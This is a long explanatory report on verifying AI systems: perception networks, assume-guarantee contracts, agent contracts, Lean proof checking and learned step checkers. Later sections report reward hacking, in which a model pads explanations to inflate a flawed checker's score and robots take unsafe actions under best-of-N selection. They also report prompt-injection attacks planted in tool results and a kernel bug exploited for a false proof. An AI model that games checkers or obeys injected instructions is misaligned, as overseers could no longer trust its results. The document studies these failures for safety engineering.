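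Earlier networks of this kind also took random numbers as input to vary the images. The verifier had to allow for every value of these numbers, including combinations that produce images no camera would take. Geng and colleagues removed the random inputs, so their network produces exactly one image for each state. On four control tasks, this made the calculated ranges of the safety margin 1.9 to 69 times narrower. But such a network cannot show the same scene in different light. Akinwande and colleagues instead use inputs with a physical meaning, such as lighting, so the verifier can cover a chosen range of conditions.

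In their main test, a car receives 20 braking commands per second and has to stop short of a stationary obstacle. Using greyscale images from an earlier image network, they proved 6,536 of the 10,000 cells of starting states safe and found an unsafe run in each of the other 3,464. The best previous method had left 3,868 cells undecided. The work took 1,043 hours on graphics processors, nearly all of it on those 3,868 cells. With colour images from their own network, they have decided 82% of the cells in 550 hours and estimate that deciding all of them would take about 3,600 hours.

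More than half of the greyscale proofs relied on working backwards. The verifier calculated the states from which a collision was still possible, then showed that the car could not be in any of them at some intermediate step. This settled 3,774 cells. Analysing several steps at once, which preserves the relations between steps, settled only three, and Akinwande and colleagues do not yet know why. By contrast, keeping relations between variables clearly helped in the comparison by Geng and colleagues.

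The colour result also depends on using a vision network that is easier to verify. In ten hours of computing, the procedure proved 120 cells safe with a convolutional network, an older design for images, but only ten with the benchmark's original network, which uses attention. The original network was much harder to verify, although its distance estimates were more than twice as accurate, with an average error of 0.17 metres compared with 0.38 for the convolutional network.

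### Why this does not carry over to tool calls

Language models are also built from attention layers, but they are far larger. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether the next token chosen by GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, stays the same when the numbers that represent its input change slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. These certificates are not strict proofs, because the method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor of 2 chosen from experiments. A factor of 1.5 certified 54%, but some of those certificates were wrong. Each certificate also covers only one token, while a single tool call takes many tokens and an agent makes many calls.

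Faster verifiers would not solve the whole problem, because some inputs don't fall into ranges that can be verified together. A distance of 10.1 metres is close to 10 metres and usually calls for similar braking, so it makes sense to verify a range of distances. Sentences have no such ranges, since "approved" and "not approved" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. One group in the network competition works around this by converting sentences and their paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers and drawing a box around each set. Two tools decided all 1,080 questions about whether a small classifier assigns everything in a box to the same class. But the proofs do not cover the language model that converts the sentences, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

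The invoice agent's surroundings are also harder to model than the braking car's. Two short equations give the car's next state, but the agent's next state depends on what a supplier or manager writes. If a verifier allowed for every possible reply, its set of possible states would soon include almost any text.

Tool calls are also discrete choices, such as "pay" or "ask for approval". Similarly, the networks in one closed-loop benchmark choose one of nine instructions for a pilot every second. CROWN-Reach checks at each step that only one instruction is possible for the whole range of states. If the bounds for an agent allowed two tool calls, the verifier would have to follow both, and the number of branches could double at every step.

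Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) add in *Making Embodied AI Reliable* that goals for robots, such as "do not harm humans", are often too vague to formalise, while pixels and neural activations carry too little meaning to write rules about. They consider end-to-end verification of such a system computationally intractable, and recommend reasoning about its modules and how their guarantees interact. The invoice-rule proof that treats the language model as an oracle already takes this modular approach, because it covers only the harness.

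## Can guarantees about parts be combined into a guarantee about the whole?

Engineers who reason about a system one component at a time need a rule for combining what they know about each component. The usual rule relies on contracts, each with an assumption A about a component's surroundings and a guarantee G about the component's own behaviour. A component meets its contract if every run that satisfies A also satisfies G, so a run in which A is false cannot violate the contract.

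### The assume-guarantee rule

Suppose the invoice agent's harness has an approval service that writes to a register and a payment tool that reads it. The approval service guarantees, without any assumption, that the register lists an invoice only after the manager has approved it. The payment tool guarantees that it pays only invoices the manager has approved, assuming that the register lists only such invoices.

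Now consider any run of the two together. The approval service takes part in it, so the register is correct. That is what the payment tool assumes, so its guarantee holds too, and the system never pays without approval. In general:

- Part 1 guarantees G₁.
- Part 2 guarantees G₂, assuming G₁.
- Therefore the two together guarantee both G₁ and G₂.

This argument avoids state explosion. If each part has 100 states, engineers check 100 states twice instead of up to 10,000 joint states.

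Usually some assumptions are left over. The approval service may rely on nobody else knowing the manager's password, and if no other part guarantees that, it becomes an assumption of the whole system. *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) gives the general formula for combining the contracts of two parts. The combined contract includes both parts' guarantees and assumes whatever either part assumes that the other does not guarantee.

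Engineers can later replace a part with one that assumes no more and guarantees no less, without rechecking the others.

Combining guarantees about parts already works on ordinary code. In *Agentic Model Checking* (2026), language-model agents propose a contract for each function of a program, and a model checker checks whether the code meets it. If a counterexample is unrealistic, the agents refine the contract and pass the change on to related functions. This technique found bugs in real drivers that were too large to check in one piece, although its proofs cover only runs up to a set bound.

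### When two parts rely on each other

The rule works because the approval service does not depend on the payment tool. Suppose the approval service also marks an invoice as approved if the payment log lists it, on the assumption that nobody would have paid it otherwise. The register and the log are then each correct as long as the other is.

If each program's contract assumes that the other program is correct, the two contracts together do not guarantee that both are always correct. Suppose one database update can write an approval and a payment at once, and each program checks the other's new entry. The two entries then justify each other, and the agent pays an invoice that nobody approved. Neither program has broken its contract, because each one's assumption was false.

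The repair is to require each guarantee to hold one step longer than its assumption. If the log has been correct up to some step, the register must still be correct at the next step, and vice versa. Both must also be correct at the start. The programs can meet this condition by checking only entries from earlier steps.

The new condition is enough to keep the register and the log correct at every step. If either ever became wrong, there would be a first step at which this happened. Both would have been correct at every earlier step, so by the new condition both would also be correct at this one, which is a contradiction.

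When the guarantees of two parts depend on each other, a proof that relies on finding the first step that breaks a guarantee works only for safety properties, because other properties can fail without any single step breaking them. Suppose the approval service is guaranteed to approve eventually if the payment tool eventually pays, and the payment tool is guaranteed to pay eventually if the approval service eventually approves. Both guarantees hold even if neither ever acts.

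*Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (2024) uses circular contracts, in which each agent in a team assumes the guarantees of all the others. It proves that any team that meets a specification of a certain form has such contracts. But the proof uses a complete description of each agent's behaviour as that agent's guarantee, so it doesn't show that the contracts can be simpler than the agents. Nobody has a complete description of a language model's behaviour, so the guarantee used in the proof can't currently be written for one.

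### Adding up failure probabilities

Most contracts for learned components hold only with some probability. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) extends contracts to inputs that vary randomly and shows that engineers can still analyse reliability part by part.

The simplest way to combine probabilities is the *union bound*. Suppose a car's perception breaks its contract on at most 0.001 of drives and its brakes break theirs on at most 0.0001. If the car is safe whenever both contracts hold, it can be unsafe only when at least one fails, so the probability of an unsafe drive is at most

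0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011

This bound holds whether the failures coincide always, sometimes or never. Assuming independence would lower it only to 0.0010999, which is almost no improvement.

The bound gets weak when there are many parts or the parts are unreliable. If a hundred parts each fail on 0.1% of runs, the system could still fail on up to 10% of runs. If four parts each fail on 25% of runs, the bound guarantees nothing, because the failure rates add up to 100%.

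Multiplication can also give a valid result without independence, if the probabilities are conditional. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, describe a care-home robot with three layers of checks. One layer compares the robot's plan with its instructions, another checks that conditions in the building are ones the robot is certified for, and the last supervises its movements. The probability that all three succeed is exactly

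P(plan) · P(conditions | plan) · P(movement | plan and conditions)

Each factor has to be measured in runs where the earlier layers succeeded. A success rate from testing a layer alone may be wrong here, because the layer may have received different inputs from the ones it gets in those runs.

Some proposed rules for combining evidence have no such justification. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* suggests that if two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote together, a conservative score for the pair might be the lower of the two, 0.6. But if the pair succeeds only when both models are right, its success rate could be as low as 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4.

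### Redundant parts and shared errors

The union bound is for systems in which every part has to work. A system with redundant parts fails only if all of them fail. Suppose two programs check invoices and each misses 1% of forgeries. If their errors are independent, only one forgery in 10,000 gets past both. But errors can be correlated, as those of the brake's sensors are in snow. Without evidence about joint errors, the best bound available is one in 100, so the second checker adds nothing to the guarantee.

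In a chain, where every step has to work, correlation helps instead, as it can over the steps of one long run.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured the correlation between agents' failures in 18,000 runs in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same model, Mistral Small, both failed in 90% of the runs in which at least one failed. Some of this overlap may come from the handover, since a poor result from one agent can mislead the next. But using a different model for the second agent reduced the association significantly, so sharing a model also contributed. Choosing a second model from a different company brought no significant further reduction.

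Shared errors can remove most of the benefit of a vote. In an example from the study, three agents each fail 39% of the time, and the group fails if at least two of them do. The group would fail 34% of the time if the errors were independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate that it would fail about 37% of the time if the errors were about as correlated as those in the experiments.

A better bound requires measuring how often the parts succeed together. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate the lowest success rate for the whole system that is compatible with all the measurements, allowing for sampling error. For one chain of four agents, results for single agents and pairs guaranteed a success rate of at least 24.6%. Adding results for groups of three raised this to 41.2%.

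Fitting a standard statistical model of the correlation is less safe. Suppose three parts each succeed 60% of the time, and every pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. All three could then succeed together anywhere from 33.0% to 46.5% of the time. A common model gives 39.2%. If the true rate is 33.0%, more data on single parts and pairs won't correct this estimate, but it will make the engineers more confident in it.

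### The emergency brake, part by part

Vin and colleagues use contracts to decide which drives need testing. They specify that a car with the emergency brake always stays more than 5 metres behind the car ahead, and they split this specification into contracts for perception, control and braking. The perception contract requires the estimated distance to be within 0.1 metres of the true distance.

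Both sensor makers' guarantees apply when the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide and there is no rain or snow. The radar and laser measurements are then within 0.1 metres of the true distance. The median of the radar, laser and camera estimates is too, because it always lies between the radar and laser measurements, so the perception contract holds even if the camera network fails completely. For example, if the true distance is 30 metres, the radar measures 30.1 and the laser measures 29.95, the median is 30.1 when the camera's estimate is 80 and 29.95 when it is 2.

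These conditions cover 35% of the simulated scenes. ScenicProver can recognise such scenes from their starting state, so it counts them as successes without simulating them and spends the whole test budget on the other 65%. The final bound comes from the union bound. Perception is accurate in at least 95.59% of drives and braking works in at least 99%, so the car keeps its distance in at least

95.59% + 99% − 100% = 94.59%

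Each of the two results has 99.9% confidence. Vin and colleagues multiply these figures to get 99.8%. This calculation requires the evidence for each contract to have been gathered independently, but the car's failures need not be independent.

The second case is a drone that flies along a wall in the wind. It has to stay more than a metre from the wall and the floor, but also approach them when it is too far away. It estimates its position by satellite and with a camera and motion sensors. Contracts cover flights with good satellite reception and limited wind, which make up 53% of the scenes.

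| | Emergency brake | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation time per method | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Scenes that need no simulation | 35% | 53% |
| Lower bound without splitting the scenes | 91.55% | 99.61% |
| Lower bound with splitting | 94.59% | 99.81% |
| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.9% |

In the drone experiment, ScenicProver guaranteed a lower failure rate than testing alone because it had about twice as many successful flights to count. Neither method found a failure. Testing alone had 1,752 successful flights, while ScenicProver had 1,738 simulated flights and 1,980 more that it could count without simulation. When n flights produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 7/n at 99.9% confidence, so the limit fell from 0.39% to 0.19%. But Vin and colleagues assume that the contracts for the drone's sensors and its response to commands always hold. If those contracts together failed on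 0.2% of flights, the advantage would disappear.

The brake result is harder to interpret. The baseline also takes the braking result and the proof about the controller as given, so it does not test the whole car. Better use of the test budget also explains little of the gain of three percentage points. Both methods estimate how often perception is accurate over the same mix of scenes, so their raw success rates should be about the same. But the rates were 93.9% for the baseline and 96.4% for the method with contracts, a larger gap than chance can plausibly explain. Perhaps the simulated radar or laser sometimes failed to meet its maker's guarantee, in which case ScenicProver counted some failures as successes. The two series of tests may also have differed in some other way. Until somebody explains the gap, ScenicProver's better result in 15 minutes than the baseline's in eight hours is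 weak evidence for the method.

Writing the proofs used to be a large part of the work. The researchers wrote the Lean proofs for the brake by hand, which took significant time, but Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statements to prove and Lean checks the proofs, so a mistake by Claude Code cannot produce a false theorem.

### Joining test results from different roads

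Engineers can also divide a drive into stretches of road. Pomalapally and colleagues simulated 1,000 drives on each of four types of stretch (a straight road, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve) and used them to estimate how a neural controller would perform on seven longer routes.

Some rules depend on what happened before the current stretch. Under the low-speed rule described earlier, a car that was slow for the last two steps of the straight road breaks the rule if it is also slow for the first two steps in the intersection. The method therefore calculates the probability of each possible count of slow steps at the end of one stretch and uses those probabilities as the starting point for the next.

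Cars may also enter the intersection faster or at a different angle than they did in the separate tests. The method corrects for this with importance sampling.

The researchers compared these estimates with 1,000 direct simulations of each route, using four specifications. For 20 of the 28 combinations of route and specification, the estimate was within five percentage points of the direct result. For seven others, it was between five and about eight points away. Sampling error alone could account for many of the smaller differences.

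The remaining estimate, the outlier mentioned earlier, was off by 0.1162. The route was a straight road followed by the other three stretches in random order, and the specification required the car to steer hard for three steps in a row at some point. Direct simulation gave a probability of 31.0%, while the combined estimate was 42.6%. On the real route, each stretch starts in whatever state the last one ended, and the separate tests covered those states too poorly for the weights to correct the error.

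Unlike the union bound, the method can overestimate safety. For a rule against nearly stopping more than once, it did so on all five routes with a fixed order, by up to 7.8 points.

Its main advantage is that one set of drives can be reused for many routes. With 15 minutes of simulation, it generated 14.6 times as many drives as direct testing, and its estimates differed from their reference values by an average of 2.9 points, compared with 3.9 for direct testing. When both methods had the same total computing time, the average differences were 3.8 points for this method and 3.9 for direct testing. Each method's reference was its own earlier result, so this comparison would not reveal a bias present in both the estimates and the reference.

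The method also assumes that the controller acts only on the current state, so it would not work for an agent whose driving depends on its memory of earlier stretches.

### How accurate does a vision network have to be?

The perception contract for the brake requires an accuracy of 0.1 metres at every distance, which is stricter than necessary for safety. Suppose the car, at its current speed, has to start braking by the time it is 20 metres from the car ahead, and the controller brakes whenever the estimated distance is below 22 metres. Then the estimate only has to be below 22 whenever the true distance is 20 or less. The network's estimate can be almost 2 metres too high at 20 metres, almost 12 metres too high at 10, and wrong by any amount at 60.

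This is the *weakest assumption* about the network. A network is safe in this system if it satisfies the assumption, and can make the car brake too late if it doesn't. A stricter contract rules out usable networks and counts harmless errors as failures, so the bound of 94.59% may be lower than it needs to be. But satisfying the weakest assumption for safety doesn't make a network useful, since a network that always returns zero satisfies it and the car would never move.

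A program can derive the weakest assumption automatically if the rest of the system has a finite model. It starts by letting the network return any estimate in any state, then rules out the estimates that lead directly to an unsafe state. If a state has no estimates left, the program treats that state as unsafe too and repeats the search. When nothing changes, the network may return any of the remaining estimates.

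When the taxiing aircraft in the earlier example is on the centre line but heading right, the weakest assumption has to rule out the three estimates that make the controller turn further right. In that state, the network can return any of the other estimates, even a wrong one, without causing an immediate violation.

Păsăreanu and colleagues derive conditions for an aircraft's vision network and use them to monitor its outputs during operation. Such a monitor has no access to the plane's true position, so it needs a condition on the outputs alone. Contract theory has a general version of this derivation, called the *quotient*, which computes the specification of a missing component from the specification of the whole system and the contracts of the existing parts.

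Deriving the assumption does not show that a real network satisfies it. Engineers still have to test the network on images and include the resulting failure rate in the union bound.

### Which rule does each composition failure break?

Bhardwaj and colleagues list four conditions for handing work from one agent to another. The first agent's output must have a form the second agent accepts. The first agent's guarantee, together with any checks during the handover, must imply what the second agent assumes. The first agent must not have permission to do anything the second agent's rules prohibit. Finally, the second agent's assumption must still hold if the first agent recovers from an error. An agent that retries after a lost connection and sends the same invoice twice could break this condition.

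These conditions and the rules for circular contracts and redundancy cover the main kinds of composition failure.

| Failure | Rule it breaks |
|---|---|
| The smiley plug-in changes the code that the weather plug-in looks for | Something must guarantee whatever a part assumes |
| A message leaves out that an invoice is in dispute | The handover must establish what the receiver assumes |
| The agent marks an invoice as approved with its correction tool, then pays it | A new part must preserve the guarantees that others rely on |
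| The heating warms the room while the windows cool it | All the guarantees must be able to hold at once |
| An agent learns from its own wrong bookkeeping entries | In a circle, each guarantee must hold one step longer than its assumption |
| Snow misleads the laser and the camera together | Failure rates can be multiplied only if errors are independent |
| Volvo's and Uber's systems both command the brakes | Two parts need a rule for sharing control |

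The Uber car in the Tempe crash could predict an object's path well only if the object's classification stayed the same, and the classifier did not guarantee that it would.

Contracts reveal such gaps only if somebody has written the assumptions down. Comparing the two plug-ins' contracts would have revealed their conflict only if one of the developers had already thought of the requirement.

### Contracts for language-model agents

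A contract for an agent can refer to its tool calls. Xiao and colleagues write assumptions about what the agent does not control, such as tool results, user messages, permissions and the actions of other agents. The guarantees cover the order, number and contents of the agent's own calls. A contract for the invoice agent could assume that the register is correct and guarantee that the agent pays only after approval, never more than the approved amount, and only once per invoice. If something goes wrong, the record shows whether the agent broke its guarantee or an assumption was false.

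Their program also searches a collection of contracts for conflicts. If one contract required the agent to pay as its next action after approval and another required it to email the supplier first, the program would report that the two cannot both hold once an approval arrives. Xiao and colleagues describe their work as a first step towards combining agent contracts. So far, they mainly use contracts to judge recorded runs and to block actions during a run, as a later section describes.

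A contract for learned policies can also divide responsibility between agents. In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026), each contract lists events and sets a minimum probability for each. Two contracts can be combined only if they share no events. Checking the combination is then easy, because each requirement concerns a single event. In a team of invoice agents, for example, the same payment could not appear in two agents' contracts.

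Researchers have begun to verify composition rules for agents in Lean. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) proves, without extra axioms, that every step of a certified run is safe. Its statistical bound, however, takes Hoeffding's inequality and the independence of the samples as axioms. Lean therefore checks what follows if an agent's runs are independent, without checking that they are.

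Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, proves a result about components arranged in a tree, where a parent lets its children take a joint step only if every child agrees and the step satisfies the parent's own conditions. If every component agrees only to changes that keep its own rules, and every parent's conditions are strong enough to enforce its specification, then the whole tree meets the specification at the top. Gopinath applies this to supervised teams of AI agents, but nobody has proved that real distributed software matches the proof's model. It is also difficult to establish that a language model never agrees to a change that breaks its rules, as the proof requires. A safer design would have ordinary code decide whether to agree.

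The biggest obstacle is the text that passes between components. A message can contain anything, so it lacks the known meaning and measurable error of a distance estimate. Xiao and colleagues use contracts whose rules a program must be able to check from the data it records. They tested these contracts on recorded attacks in which outsiders had planted instructions in tool results. In 82% of the attacks that the contracts missed, the agent made no malicious tool call, and some of these attacks worked through the text of its reply. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call with values that were legitimate in themselves.

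Small violations of an assumption are also hard to handle when the assumption concerns meaning. If a distance sensor is off by 0.12 metres instead of 0.1, engineers can usually calculate how much less room the car has. Bensalem and colleagues want contracts for agents to weaken gradually in the same way, but this requires a measure of how far a message is from satisfying an assumption, and no adequate measure exists for meaning. They also point out that agents can mislead one another with a selection of true statements, none of which is malicious. A contract that checks each message separately would accept them all.

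Even when a contract's meaning is clear, the probability that a component meets it may be uncertain. Each step of an agent's run depends on the text before it, so a thousand steps from one run are not a thousand independent tests. The same contracts can apply to a new version of the model, but the probability that it meets them has to be estimated again.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that safe deployment requires at least three separate layers of checks, because information about the plan, the surroundings and the robot's movement becomes available at different times. This is a strong argument for checking at all three times. But the claim that three layers are necessary is partly a matter of definition, because they count a single component that checks at three times as a hidden version of the three-layer architecture.

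Engineers can often make contracts easier to write by narrowing the interface. If the agent that reads the company's mail has to fill in a form with a field for disputes, the payment agent's contract can forbid paying any invoice with that field set to "yes". That contract is then as precise as one for ordinary code. The mail-reading agent may still overlook a dispute and enter "no", so its contract needs a failure rate measured on real mail.

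## Can a chain of reasoning be checked step by step?

The agent that reads a company's mail needs a measured failure rate because no program can tell whether it understood an email. In some kinds of work, especially mathematical proof, a program can check every step, so even an unreliable model can produce a very long chain of reasoning without an error.

### Retries instead of errors

Suppose a language model proposes the steps of an argument, and each proposal is right 60% of the time. Without checking, the chance that 100 steps are all right is 0.6¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10²². If a checker accepts every right step and rejects every wrong one, and the model tries again after each rejection, all 100 accepted steps are right. The model needs 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 attempts per step on average, or about 167 for the whole chain.

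It is important that the checker is *sound*, meaning that it never accepts a wrong step. If it also rejected half of the right steps, the number of attempts would double, but no errors would get through.

A small leak changes this. Suppose the checker accepts 2% of wrong steps. Out of 1,000 proposals, it accepts the 600 right ones and 8 of the 400 wrong ones, so 8/608 = 1.3% of the accepted steps are wrong. The chance that 100 accepted steps are all right is then

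(600/608)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.27

The leak does more harm on difficult steps, because the model makes more wrong proposals for each right one.

| | Model right 60% of the time | Model right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts for 100 steps with a perfect checker | 167 | 1,000 |
| Accepted steps that are wrong, with a 2% leak | 1.3% | 15% |
| Chance that 100 accepted steps are all right, with a 2% leak | 27% | Less than one in ten million |

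The worst case is a model that tries to prove something false. Every attempt is wrong, so a sound checker rejects them all, and further attempts only use more computing time. If the leaky checker's mistakes are independent, it has a 64% chance of accepting at least one of 50 attempts and a 98% chance of accepting at least one of 200, so a model that keeps trying will eventually get a false result accepted.

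Even a perfect checker does not guarantee progress. A model can make a thousand valid steps that lead nowhere.

### Two long proofs from 2026

In Lean, the sound checker is a program called the *kernel*. It accepts a theorem only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms or from theorems it has already accepted. Authors can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof, but Lean lists everything a finished theorem depends on, and the list includes the gap.

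Anthropic had a smaller team of agents prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean before the thousand described earlier. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the smaller team produced the first complete computer-checked proof in August 2026, using about six billion tokens of output. Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The successful team worked from a shared graph of theorem statements, which showed what each theorem relied on and what remained to be proved.

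Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes the work day by day. Agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only reasoned about. If both had missed it, Lean would still have rejected every attempted proof, so the mistake would have wasted work without making the theorem unsound.

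The platform that held the graph checked each theorem separately, assuming that the theorems directly below it were true. This is the assume-guarantee rule again, with the same weakness, because theorems that depended on one another in a circle could all pass. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single Lean project, where a theorem can use only earlier ones. A second checker, nanoda, also accepted the whole proof.

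Two months later, the company Axiom Math finished a longer project, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of all finite symmetries, and the original proof that the list of them is complete takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, besides many misprints and missing conditions. One flaw, in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, forced the team to take a different route.

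Axiom's project had much more human direction. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 human contributors and describe a blueprint of the proof that they gave the agents at the start.

| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Classification of finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | Dozens |
| Time | 11 days | 24 days |
| Lean code | 13 million lines | 43.1 million lines |
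| Human direction | The one-line goal, occasional priorities and encouragement | A blueprint, and direction by engineers and mathematicians |

Both results show that unreliable agents can build very long chains when a sound checker examines every step. They don't show how many of the agents' attempts failed, or that the intermediate theorems are useful to anyone else. Anthropic's versions of several famous theorems cover only the special cases that the Fermat proof needs. The proof is also hard to maintain. When the team moved it to a newer version of Lean and its library, 19% of the proof files needed individual repair.

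### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement in the Lean file, but not that the statement means what its author intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. It fails because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

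If a misstatement made a theorem impossible to prove, people would notice the mistake when their proofs failed. A misstatement that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous, because the proof still succeeds. For Fermat's Last Theorem, this risk is very small, because the statement is one line long and a separate tool confirmed that the proved theorem matches a reference version fixed in advance.

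The classification is harder to inspect. According to Buzzard, its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, including definitions of most of the 26 exceptional groups. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are correct is that Axiom's proof works. This is good evidence because a random mistake in a definition would probably make the statement false, and so impossible to prove. It is weaker evidence against a mistake that turns the statement into a different theorem that is also true.

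Readers can also be wrong about which theorem Lean has checked. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026. Buzzard estimates that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it is meant to check. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot to translate a faulty argument about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 into Lean. The argument factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and concludes that it is never negative for x ≥ −1, but that product is −1 at x = 0. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true, but Lean's check gave no evidence that the user's argument was valid.

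Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. At one point the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code needs five. They argue that Lean has checked the theorem but not the paper's proof of it, which still needs human review. They do not claim that the paper is wrong.

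### Bugs in the proof checker

The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean's creator de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. The proof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, which had a different bug. The Lean team released a fix for the kernel within days, and nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug.

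Researchers disagree about how much a second checker adds. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, writes that he knows of no case in which a second checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura replies in effect that the false proof had to exploit two unrelated bugs at once, and that an up-to-date version of nanoda would have stopped it. Both points can be true, because a safeguard against rare errors will seldom have anything to catch.

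*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a new proof checker for Lean that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. A compiler bug could still make con-leche misbehave, so a second version, written in the programming language Rust, checks the same proofs. In November, mathematicians used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner, who designed con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

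Some apparent failures of Lean come from trusting more than the kernel. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits made Lean accept a fake proof a few lines long. Lean lets users treat the result of compiled code as a proof. For one operation on text, Lean's definition gave an empty string and the compiled code gave a non-empty one. Any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. A reader could have detected the problem by checking the fake proof's list of axioms, which contained an extra entry for the compiler. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

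### Learned step checkers

Most reasoning is not written in Lean, so developers also train neural networks to judge steps in ordinary language. Such a network is called a *process reward model*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as an estimate of

q(zₜ is correct | x, z₁, …, zₜ)

where x is the question and z₁ to zₜ are the steps so far. An *outcome reward model* judges only the complete answer.

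The method became well known through *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. People labelled about 800,000 steps in a model's solutions to mathematics problems, and a second model learned to predict the labels. It scored each solution by multiplying together the probabilities that each step was correct. When choosing among 1,860 solutions to each problem, it picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome model.

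Because human labels are expensive, *Math-Shepherd* (2023), by Peiyi Wang and colleagues, replaced them by having a model finish each partial solution several times and counting how often it reached the known answer. This measures whether a step is promising, which is not quite the same as whether it is valid, because a model may recover from a wrong step. *ScalePRM* (2025) needs neither human labels nor known answers, and uses more computation on verification to produce the training signal.

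These checkers are far from sound. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests 29 step checkers on leading models' solutions to recent, difficult problems. People spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps of these solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3 on them, though it had scored 78.3 on an older test of finding errors, then the best result for a model of its kind. A checker's measured error therefore applies only to reasoning about as difficult as the reasoning it was tested on.

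Newer methods put more work into each check. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) rewrites a proof as separate modules with stated assumptions and conclusions, then has a model check each module. The agent in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) fills in the details of each step and rechecks whenever it finds a flaw. It rejected every invalid proof in a test set, including some written to sound convincingly formal, but failed to verify three valid ones. The researchers chose these proofs by hand, so the result does not give an error rate for other proofs.

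### Selecting for a checker's approval

A checker's error rate on ordinary solutions can understate how often it will mislead a system that uses it to choose among many solutions. Suppose a checker overrates one wrong solution in a hundred. This rarely matters if a model writes a single solution. But if the model writes a thousand and the system selects the one with the highest score, about ten will be overrated, and any of them could be chosen.

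*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measures reward hacking in simulated robots that consider N possible actions and take the one a verifier rates highest. In one group of tasks, the robots safely completed 82% of tasks when N was 30 and 70% when it was 75, while safety violations rose from 10% to 18%. The researchers selected this group because it showed the effect strongly. With a perfect verifier, considering more actions raised safe completion across all 60 test cases from 43.8% to 49.8%.

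The checker comes under even more pressure when a model is trained to score well on it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the true quality of an explanation is known exactly. A written rule allows or blocks an action depending on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, and a program can work out which features decided each case. A small language model had to explain the decisions by citing those features.

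When the researchers used the exact score as the reward, the model's score on new rules rose from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two runs. They then rewarded the model using a flawed checker that tests only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. Irrelevant extra features do not lower that checker's score, so the model learned to add them, in one case citing eight features when three had determined the decision. The checker's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell to 0.667. The true score also fell in all ten repeat runs, though the size of the drop varied and it was statistically clear in only seven.

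Not every flaw has this effect, and a language model acting as judge did no harm in the same experiment. Arunkumar and colleagues could partly predict the harmful cases before training by measuring how often a checker prefers the worse of two explanations. The flawed checker did so 20.8% of the time. A checker that looked only at whether the explanation named the right decision did no better than chance, at 50.4%.

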